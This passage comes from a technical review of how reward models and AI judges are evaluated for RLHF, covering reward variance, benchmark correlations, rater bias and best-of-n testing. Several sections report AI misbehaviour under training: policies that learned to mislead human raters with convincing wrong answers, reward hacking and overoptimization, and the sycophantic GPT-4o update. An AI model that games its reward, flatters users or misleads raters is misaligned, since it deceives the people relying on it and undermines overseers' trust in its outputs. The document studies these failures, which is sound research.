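| D | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs correctly. The flawed model reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Both models' rewards span the full range from −1 to 1, but nearly all of the accurate model's range is the gap between D and the other three. The accurate model's reward variance is about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for the flawed model.

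In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. With three equally likely answers, each answer's probability at first changes at a rate of (its score − the average score)/9.

- With the accurate model, the average score is 0.98. A gains probability at a rate of 0.02/9, C loses it at the same rate, and B stays the same. True quality rises at a rate of 0.02/9, or 0.002.
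- With the flawed model, the average score is 0.4. A gains at a rate of 0.6/9, while B loses at 0.4/9 and C at 0.2/9. True quality rises at a rate of (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4)/9, or 0.044.

The flawed model's higher reward variance therefore makes the policy improve 20 times as fast at first. With enough training, both models would lead the policy to write A almost every time. Accuracy still affects the final policy, because training would have ended with B if the flawed model had scored B above A.

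Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance drops a thousandfold, this lower bound rises tenfold. For policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. These results don't apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

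### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using another reward model as the gold evaluator. Five proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the gold evaluator did but compressed the scores. The team put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variances.

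| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

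The team built the sixth proxy to have low variance, and it strongly affects correlations across the six models. Accuracy on the policy's answers ranks the other five in exactly the same order as reward variance, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations for ordinary reward models. Accuracy on other models' answers, which benchmarks usually measure, ranks them in nearly the reverse order. Razin and colleagues found that proxies that were accurate only on other models' answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise treats a judge's agreement on human-written stories and its agreement on a policy's changing outputs as different measurements.

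The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. For the first few passes, training on some proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold evaluator, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the gold score stopped rising earlier with a proxy than with the gold evaluator, and it could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains did not lead to higher gold scores.

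The training algorithm matters too. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). In a group with one each of A, B and C, the accurate model's scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the flawed model's become 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. The 20-fold difference disappears, and training is now slightly faster with the accurate model. But GRPO can't recover an order from identical scores, and when scores are almost identical it magnifies whatever noise separates them.

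Nearly constant rewards may have slowed learning in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed test but gave almost the same reward to all four answers in each group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and trained the policy that an outside evaluator, GPT-4o, scored highest. The evidence is thin because the paper checked reward variation on only eight groups per judge, after 800 training steps. By then, a policy may have learned to get top marks from its judge for every answer, so constant rewards could be a result of training as well as a cause of slow learning.

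Developers have had the same problem in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that scores for single answers used only about a quarter of the reward range within each group, and that pairwise comparisons worked better. Under the developers' first training recipe, the policy still ended up exploiting its reward model.

### Human votes on the trained models

All of these tests replaced human judgment with a gold model or a set of benchmark tasks. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked which of its statistics predicted what people thought of the trained models.

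The researchers chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer was labeled as chosen and a randomly ranked answer as rejected. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with three baselines that hadn't had this training. Over six days, users who didn't know which models they were comparing cast 12,190 votes.

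Five of the nine trained models scored higher on Arena than the original model, which scored 1178, and the other four scored slightly lower. The best, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, which on the usual Elo scale means people would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. The model trained with Nemotron-4-340B, the reward model with by far the most parameters, had the lowest score, 1172.

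The statistics differed greatly in how well they predicted these scores:

- Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80.
- Accuracy on answers with a checkable result, such as math problems, also predicted the votes, but less well.
- Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ between the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking had almost no relation to the votes.
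- RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with them.

The ranking correlations may have failed because they measure system-level agreement, which can be high even when text-level agreement is weak. Athene-RM-70B agreed with people on only 66.6% of individual pairs, but its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with theirs, because random errors averaged out. DPO trains on individual pairs, where those errors remain. Frick and colleagues also suggest that a reward model's weak categories matter because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

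These results support a static check if it measures agreement on individual answers. But with nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96. The best figure is also probably too high, because the team compared many statistics in many categories. The negative result for RewardBench is weak evidence about the benchmark in general, since the team chose reward models that already did well on it. DPO also used a fixed set of the original model's answers, so the policy could not search for answers that the reward model would overrate. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimization and require different properties in a reward model.

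### Newer tests

Tests published since then have mostly found weak correlations. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with reward models that write a rationale before they choose an answer. The policies' results had a correlation of only 0.37 with the reward models' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, and also correlated weakly with their accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human preferences. The HelpSteer3 accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, so a low correlation is unsurprising. But a stricter HelpSteer3 score that also checked the rationale had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results. This suggests that some reward models choose the right answer for reasons that fail once a policy optimizes against them.

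*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusted accuracy to account for how much harm each ranking error does in training. The adjusted versions predicted gains in the gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that accuracy is a very poor way to choose reward models that guide a policy word by word as it writes. These reward models need to give useful scores to unfinished answers, while benchmarks usually test complete ones.

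Some benchmarks predict the trained model's performance much better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models using GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the results. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%, a correlation of at least 0.77. For answers tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark correlated significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks did. Static tests can therefore predict the results of reinforcement learning, but a developer needs evidence that a particular benchmark predicts the kind of result they want. Some researchers now redesign benchmarks to predict overoptimization directly.

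Weak correlations may also mean that the choice between decent reward models often matters little. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which would fit the nearly identical PPO results of the nine reward models from the Tulu lineage. But the choice did matter among the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training with the one that scored highest on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average from 54.1 to only 54.5, while training with one that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark raised it to 60.7.

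## When human ratings are the wrong standard

Frick and colleagues used Chatbot Arena users' votes to decide which trained model was best. An evaluator that predicted those votes perfectly would also reproduce every mistake the voters made. If people make the same mistakes as one another when judging answers, bringing an evaluator into closer agreement with them can't correct those mistakes, and training on their judgments may make the mistakes more common.

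### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if raters agree with one another, and valid if the ratings reflect the quality a team wants to measure. Teams usually report only reliability, because they can calculate it from the ratings alone. To check validity, they need another source of information about quality.

Suppose each rating is the sum of true quality, a bias that all raters share (such as a liking for confident answers) and that rater's individual error. The three parts are independent, with variances of 4, 5 and 1. Two raters share the first two parts, so their ratings correlate at 9/10, or 0.90, but a single rating correlates with true quality at only √(4/10), or 0.63. Averaging ratings from many raters cancels their individual errors but leaves the shared bias, so the correlation with true quality never exceeds √(4/9), or 0.67.

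An evaluator that reproduced the average rating exactly would have a correlation of 1 with the ratings but 0.67 with quality. If quality and rater bias both follow bell curves, and a team selected outputs until this evaluator's score rose by 9 points, 4 of those points would come from higher quality and 5 from the raters' bias.

Real ratings can also be consistent for the wrong reason. Dai and colleagues describe two studies by the developers of RoSE, a summarization benchmark. In one, people rated summaries without seeing the original text. In the other, they rated whether each summary covered the text's important information, which nobody can judge without the text. The two sets of ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.926. Systems that write well may also choose content well, but we would also expect a correlation this high if people in the second study had mostly rated how well the summaries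 were written.

The rating procedure matters too. The RoSE study found that reference-based metrics generally correlated better with ratings from people who had seen a reference summary, and could correlate negatively with ratings from people who hadn't. Another study that Dai and colleagues cite found that people scored a summary lower when a reference appeared beside it, even when the reference was false.

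### JudgeBench and correct answers

A shared bias is most likely when correctness is harder to see than style. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowd raters who have little time to check a difficult proof or program may prefer the answer that is longer or seems more plausible. They built a benchmark for judges in which the labels come from known answers instead of preferences:

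1. Take hard questions that a program can grade, from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding.
2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times.
3. Keep the questions that it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Since one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The team also removed answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

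The table compares five judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, an older benchmark that measures agreement with human preferences. All five used the same prompt and scoring rule. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and a contradictory verdict counted as wrong.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0% | 52.3% |
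| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.5% | 64.3% |

The last three judges agree with people at almost the same rate, but they are as much as 12 points apart in recognizing correct answers. Agreement was still informative, because when one benchmark scores a judge clearly higher than another, the other benchmark never reverses their order.

The best judge in the paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting, scored 80.9%. Five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best judges perform now.

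A judge that guesses at random would score 25% on Tan and colleagues' test, as on Singh and colleagues', because it has to pick the right answer in both orders, so GPT-4o did better than chance. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, which is right for reward models because they score each answer separately. The pairs were also especially hard for GPT-4o, because they came from questions it answered inconsistently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers instead, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

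JudgeBench shows that a judge can agree well with people and still often fail to recognize a correct answer. The paper reports no crowd ratings of its answer pairs, so it doesn't show whether people fail on them too.

### Ratings that share a cause

Teams often ask raters to score several qualities at once, and a metric can then correlate with the ratings of a quality it doesn't measure. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) begins with an odd result on SummEval. Of all the metrics, METEOR, which matches a summary's words with those of a reference, correlated best with fluency ratings (Kendall's τ of 0.61). ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, correlated best with factual consistency ratings (0.71).

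These are the metrics mentioned earlier that mostly missed ungrammatical verbs and wrong names. The team damaged one system's summaries at a time, including by shuffling sentences to harm coherence. A metric passed if it ranked the damaged system below any system that the damaged one had beaten by a significant margin before the change. The best metrics for fluency and coherence failed for all 17 systems, and the best one for consistency failed for 15. When people ranked a sample of nine damaged systems, all nine fell in the ranking.

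A shared cause can make a metric correlate with a quality it doesn't measure. Suppose a metric measures only relevance, meaning how well a summary picks out the important content, and its scores correlate with relevance at 0.8. Suppose also that relevance correlates with fluency at 0.75, because developers try to improve everything at once and systems that choose content well also tend to write well. If the metric and fluency have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. Among summaries that are equally relevant, the correlation would be zero.

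Ernst and colleagues sorted 1,700 summaries into five groups by relevance rating and recalculated the correlations between metrics and human ratings within each group. For metrics designed to measure relevance, the correlations with fluency, coherence and consistency changed by a median of 66% to 82%, mostly downward. Grouping by any of the other three ratings changed the correlations with relevance by only 8% to 18%.

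Relevance can't be the whole explanation, though. METEOR's correlation with relevance was 0.43, lower than its correlation with fluency, and a metric connected to fluency only through relevance should correlate more strongly with relevance. With 17 systems, the difference could be due to chance. Another possible cause is copying, since a summary that copies sentences from the article will usually be both grammatical and accurate.

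Optimization can separate qualities that were previously correlated. If a team trained a summarizer on METEOR because it has a 0.61 correlation with fluency, they would be rewarding word overlap, and the reward would not stop the grammar from getting worse.

### Training that misleads the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* distinguishes the gap between a reward model and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people want. A policy can exploit either gap, but the paper's experiments measure only the first, and it names the absence of the second as their main limitation. It gives the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

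In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the second gap in language models. (A different Wen led the study of ten reward models with noisy labels.) The models did two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

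For the questions, the team trained one reward model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they first watched how people check code and found that people write an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while the raters correlated with one another at 0.63. It would therefore have passed the usual check about as well as the judge of sentencing factors that Chen and colleagues used. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

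After training the models with PPO, the team had people judge answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after training |
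|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the rise.

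A lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' errors either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In the question task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

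### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute Wen and colleagues' claim that their training was standard practice. They read the code and found that neither reward model was given the text that the questions were about, so neither could check an answer against it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of texts that average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o rate whether these fragments were enough to answer the questions, and it rated them insufficient for 86–88% of the examples, which would leave the policy little to learn except how to argue.

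They then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, using a newer base model that could read the full text and reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the text from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance.

The critics did not test the other two setups because of wait times and costs, and they did not repeat the human study. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real raters can't check long texts either.

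The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models mislead people, but it doesn't invalidate the human measurements. When a reward could not distinguish correct answers from convincing ones, training produced wrong answers that more people accepted. How often developers train under such conditions is still unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial release provides less detailed evidence from outside the laboratory. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

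OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations before the release, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that test behavior. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

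The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It gives no figures, and the update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But the favorable A/B tests show that users did approve of the update, so predicting their approval more accurately would not have prevented the release. User approval was the wrong thing to rely on. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

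### What better raters can fix

One reply is to use experts, who can catch errors that others miss. Professional translators do this when they mark up translations, and OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that its users had not reported. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that trained experts usually agree with one another more than crowdworkers do. Higher agreement makes ratings more reliable, but they can still be wrong if the experts share a bias.

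Expert raters may also be experts in the wrong subject. Dai and colleagues point out that in summarization research, "expert" usually means someone with experience in summarization or language processing. Such a person can classify a factual error but may not know what a doctor or a patient needs from the summary of a consultation. Dai and colleagues want the people who write and read such summaries to help design the ratings.

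Giving raters more time helps when they could find the error but lack the time to look. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. But extra time for the people who label training data does little if the reward model has no access to what they checked. The training labels in that study were judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the policy trained on them still became more misleading.

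Tools that help raters have a similar limit. The programming raters could run code, but the trained model's programs could pass the tests they thought of and still be wrong. Language models can help by writing more tests or criticizing an answer, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help haven't tried it on misleading errors. On JudgeBench, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems, so models may be least useful on the hard problems that raters need help with.

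### Verifiable answers and effects on users

Checking answers directly removes the rater's bias from the reward. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the other rewards.

An objective check protects only the parts of a response it covers. In the question task, the control rewarded the choice of answer and ignored the argument, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. A check can also be too weak. The two easiest tests checked each program objectively, yet training on them produced the misleading programs. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or giving career advice, have no answer key.

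Mehri and colleagues proposed looking beyond dialogue metrics' correlation with human judgments to the effect that dialogue systems have on users. For example, a tutoring system's quality can be measured by learning gain, the difference between students' test scores before and after they use it. Researchers could then design a metric for tutoring dialogues to predict learning gain instead of ratings. Mehri and colleagues still wanted metrics to correlate strongly with human judgment, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that correlation with ratings leads to wrong conclusions about dialogue metrics.

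Measuring learning gain would expose a tutor that students like but learn nothing from. It takes longer than collecting ratings, though, and needs a comparison group, because students may improve for other reasons. Learning gain is also measured over a whole course of conversations, so it is little help in identifying which replies were good.

Some measures of a system's effects on users are no more reliable than ratings. For recommendation systems, Mehri and colleagues suggest counting how often people follow the advice, but a persuasive system that gives bad advice would also score well. The usage patterns in OpenAI's A/B tests also measured effects on users. To catch a system that pleases or persuades people without helping them, a team has to measure something that pleasing or persuading them can't improve on its own, such as a student's score on a test taken without the tutor.

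## Testing evaluators under optimization

Developers can test an evaluator by optimizing outputs against it at several strengths, then judging the results by a standard that the optimizer did not use. This procedure, validation under optimization, shows whether quality rises, levels off or falls as optimization gets stronger.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) called optimizing against a metric a natural way to evaluate it. The team sampled summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and used ROUGE and three reward models separately to choose the best of up to 2,048. Choosing by ROUGE gave much worse summaries than choosing by the reward models, and their quality declined much sooner as the number of samples grew. A correlation with human ratings could have shown that ROUGE was the weaker evaluator, but not how many samples it could choose among before quality declined.

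### Setting up a test

The optimizer in the test should resemble the one the team will use, because the properties an evaluator needs depend on its use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compares two uses of evaluators for coding agents. A filter for training data has to keep good samples, and enough of them. Raising the minimum score from 8 to 10 left better samples, but cut their number from 118–139 to 18–30. Reinforcement learning needs correct rankings and scores that differ enough to learn from. The evaluators that ranked samples best were not always the best filters.

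Tests should also use the evaluator in its final form. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges either marked each criterion true/false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true/false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings also produced fewer ties, which probably helped.

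Even the input format can change the result. Gui and colleagues used a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B to select from the same 128,000 answers to math problems in two input formats. Accuracy showed no clear decline up to n = 256 when the input included both the question and the answer, but with the answer alone, it peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The missing question can't fully explain the drop, because masking the question within the usual chat format caused no clear decline.

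The outside standard can be human ratings, an answer key or a separate judge. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) trained models to write job-search queries, with Qwen3-8B as the judge. A larger judge from another model family, Llama 3.3 70B, then graded 1,000 of the results using a different rubric. The study treated score differences below about 0.03 as ties. It also trained one model on a simpler rubric that did not penalize copying the user's profile word for word. A control like this is useful in any such test because it checks whether the outside standard can detect a bad reward. If it can't, a good score under that standard doesn't show that a reward is sound.

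The final ratings also have to be fresh, because ratings that a team has used to choose an evaluator or a value of n can't measure how well that choice worked. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems of equal quality and reported each system's best score among the versions its developers had tried. The system with more versions won 71–88% of the time. Scoring on held-out items kept the bias below 0.4 percentage points.

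### Three tests and the claims they support

| Test | Work for each new evaluator | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking varied answers to one prompt | Score a fixed set of labeled answers | The evaluator recognizes good answers of these kinds |
| Best-of-n curve | Score n answers per prompt and have people rate the winners at several values of n | Selecting this model's answers helps, up to the largest n tested |
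| Full training run | Train a policy and have people rate its outputs at several checkpoints | Training helps with this policy, algorithm and length of run |

A team can reuse the same labels to run the ranking test on every evaluator. The test measures the recovery rate for choices among the labeled answers, but it doesn't include a search for answers that the evaluator overrates.

Best-of-n sampling does search for them. If an answer key or earlier ratings can supply scores for all K answers to a prompt, those answers are enough to compute the whole best-of-n curve up to n = K. In a random subset of n answers, the evaluator picks the answer it ranks jth from the bottom of all K with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

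For example, suppose people rate four answers at 3, 5, 9 and 4, listed from the evaluator's lowest score to its highest. The evaluator's top answer is chosen in half of the possible pairs, its second in a third and its third in a sixth. The average rating for best-of-2 is therefore 4/2 + 9/3 + 5/6, or 5.83. It is 5.25 for a random answer, 5.25 for best-of-3 and 4 for best-of-4, so the average rating is highest at n = 2.

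Frick and colleagues summarize such curves, up to n = 32, by their highest point, their end point and their average squared error compared with perfect selection. A curve that ends below its highest point is a sign of overoptimization.

A team can also use the curve to limit n. Gui and colleagues chose a limit for each reward model using half of their data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations of model and task where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was less than 1 point.

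### How far a correlation reaches

Correlation is enough to predict the expected result of best-of-2. Suppose we replace each score for a prompt with its percentile u, and let r be the correlation between u and true quality. The expected quality of best-of-2 is the integral of 2u·q(u), where q(u) is average quality at percentile u. The correlation depends on the same integral, so best-of-2 raises expected quality by exactly r/√3 (about 0.58r) standard deviations. Two evaluators with the same r therefore give the same expected gain at n = 2, but their gains can differ at any larger n.

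Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the effect of even gentler optimization. They collect at least two human ratings of each output in a sample, then predict the gain in human score as

A√d + Bd,

where d is the KL divergence. A is √2 times the correlation between the evaluator and the human scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores. B corrects for the curve's bend.

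On WMT translations, the forecast for d = 0.10 was off by an average of 0.085 points, and the average gain was 0.85. Using A alone, the forecast was off by 0.13, so correlation accounted for most of its accuracy. But Choi and colleagues tested the forecast only up to d = 0.10, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19. Four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they checked fell within the tested range.

The forecast was also tested on a policy trained lightly with DPO, with a separate reward model as the standard. The policy gained about half as much as ideal optimization would have at the same divergence.

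### Two judges with the same correlation

Suppose a team is choosing between two judges. The table gives the average quality of the answers at each level of a judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are made up.

| Position in the judge's ranking | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 41.2 | 40 |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 55.5 | 60 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 90 | 70 |
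| Top 1% | 15 | 75 |

Judge A is better at finding excellent answers, but it gives most of its very highest scores to bad answers. If quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between percentile and quality is 0.69 for both judges. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. Repeating this calculation for each score level gives the two curves.

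| n | Quality with judge A | Quality with judge B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | Either |
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.0 | Either |
| 4 | 63.5 | 62.4 | A |
| 16 | 72.5 | 68.9 | A |
| 64 | 54.4 | 72.4 | B |
| 256 | 20.7 | 74.6 | B |

Judge A is better from n = 3 to n = 26, and judge B is better after that. Judge A is therefore the better choice for a team that can draw only 16 samples and won't raise n much further. Judge B needs about 68 samples to match judge A's result at 16, but it is the right choice for a team that will use hundreds. Judge B is also safer to try in training, since a policy could learn to write the bad answers that judge A scores highest.

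Suppose single ratings of the winners have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point gap at n = 64, the team needs about 30 ratings per judge. For the 3.6-point gap at n = 16, it needs about 770. Choosing between two decent judges at low n therefore takes many more ratings than finding a large failure.

### From selection to training

Best-of-n takes much less compute than training, so it would be a convenient way to predict the result of training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people judged the outputs of best-of-n and PPO about equally good when the two methods had reached the same average reward, which agrees with the gold-model results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To forecast training from a best-of-n curve, a team should therefore match the two methods by proxy score rather than KL divergence.

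A reward model that does well in best-of-n can still fail in PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained several reward models and used a larger one to judge the results. Three did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of those three quickly made the policy worse in PPO.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score each step of a math solution, in three increasingly demanding ways: editing solutions, searching for token strings that raise the score, and training a policy on the scores. The models correctly gave reworded versions of correct solutions nearly the same score, but they often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. The paper reports that the trained policy received nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the math right.

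Developers might avoid some full training runs by previewing the trained policy. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. For each existing policy, it measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of each answer. It then fits weights so that the weighted sum of these changes predicts the new reward, and uses the same weights to combine the policies when generating text.

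Blending the old policies recovered most of the gain from real training when the new reward was a mixture of the old ones. For other rewards, a score calculated beforehand indicates whether the existing policies are close enough to use. People could then rate the blend's outputs as a preview before anyone trains on the new reward. But the blend would probably miss an exploit that only the new evaluator rewards, so good results from a preview are weaker evidence than good results from a training run.

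### The degree of overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce a best-of-n curve to one number and ask which cheap benchmarks predict it. They fit the formula R = x(α − βx) from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to two curves, where x is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve f(x) shows the quality of the answers when the outside standard itself does the choosing, and g(x) shows it when the reward model does. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under f:

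γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where k is the largest x tested, about 2.4 for n = 1,024.

A γ of 0 means that the reward model chooses as well as the standard at every n. The name is a little misleading, because γ counts all missed gains, not only declines in quality. A reward model that always achieved half of the possible gain would have a γ of 0.5 even if quality never fell, and one that chose at random would have a γ of 1. γ also depends on k. In the example with two judges, judge A would have the lower γ if the test stopped at n = 16, but judge B would have the lower γ if it continued to n = 256.

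Kim and colleagues tested 14 open reward models, five of them process reward models, on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school math problems. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, each wrote 1,024 answers per problem. The team judged answers by two standards, the correctness of the final answer and the score from the best of the 14 reward models.

For the Mistral policy, with correctness as the standard, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. It strongly predicted best-of-64 accuracy, partly because best-of-64 on the same problems is one point on the curve used to compute γ. The PPO results are more independent evidence. Across the ten reward models used to train the Mistral policy, γ explained about 75% of the variation in final accuracy.

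The Llama results add less confirmation than they seem to. For 12 of the 14 reward models, γ by the second standard is 0.567 times γ by the first, almost to the third decimal place. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

### Sixteen benchmark designs

Kim and colleagues then scored the reward models on 16 benchmarks built from the same 500 problems. The benchmarks differed in who wrote the answers, how many there were and how the team counted successes. The table shows how much of the variation in γ each of seven benchmarks explained, using the Mistral policy and correctness as the standard.

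| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | What counts | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | Correct answer scores higher | 3% |
| One, written by a person | One, from a random model | Correct answer scores higher | 25% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Correct answer scores higher | 82% |
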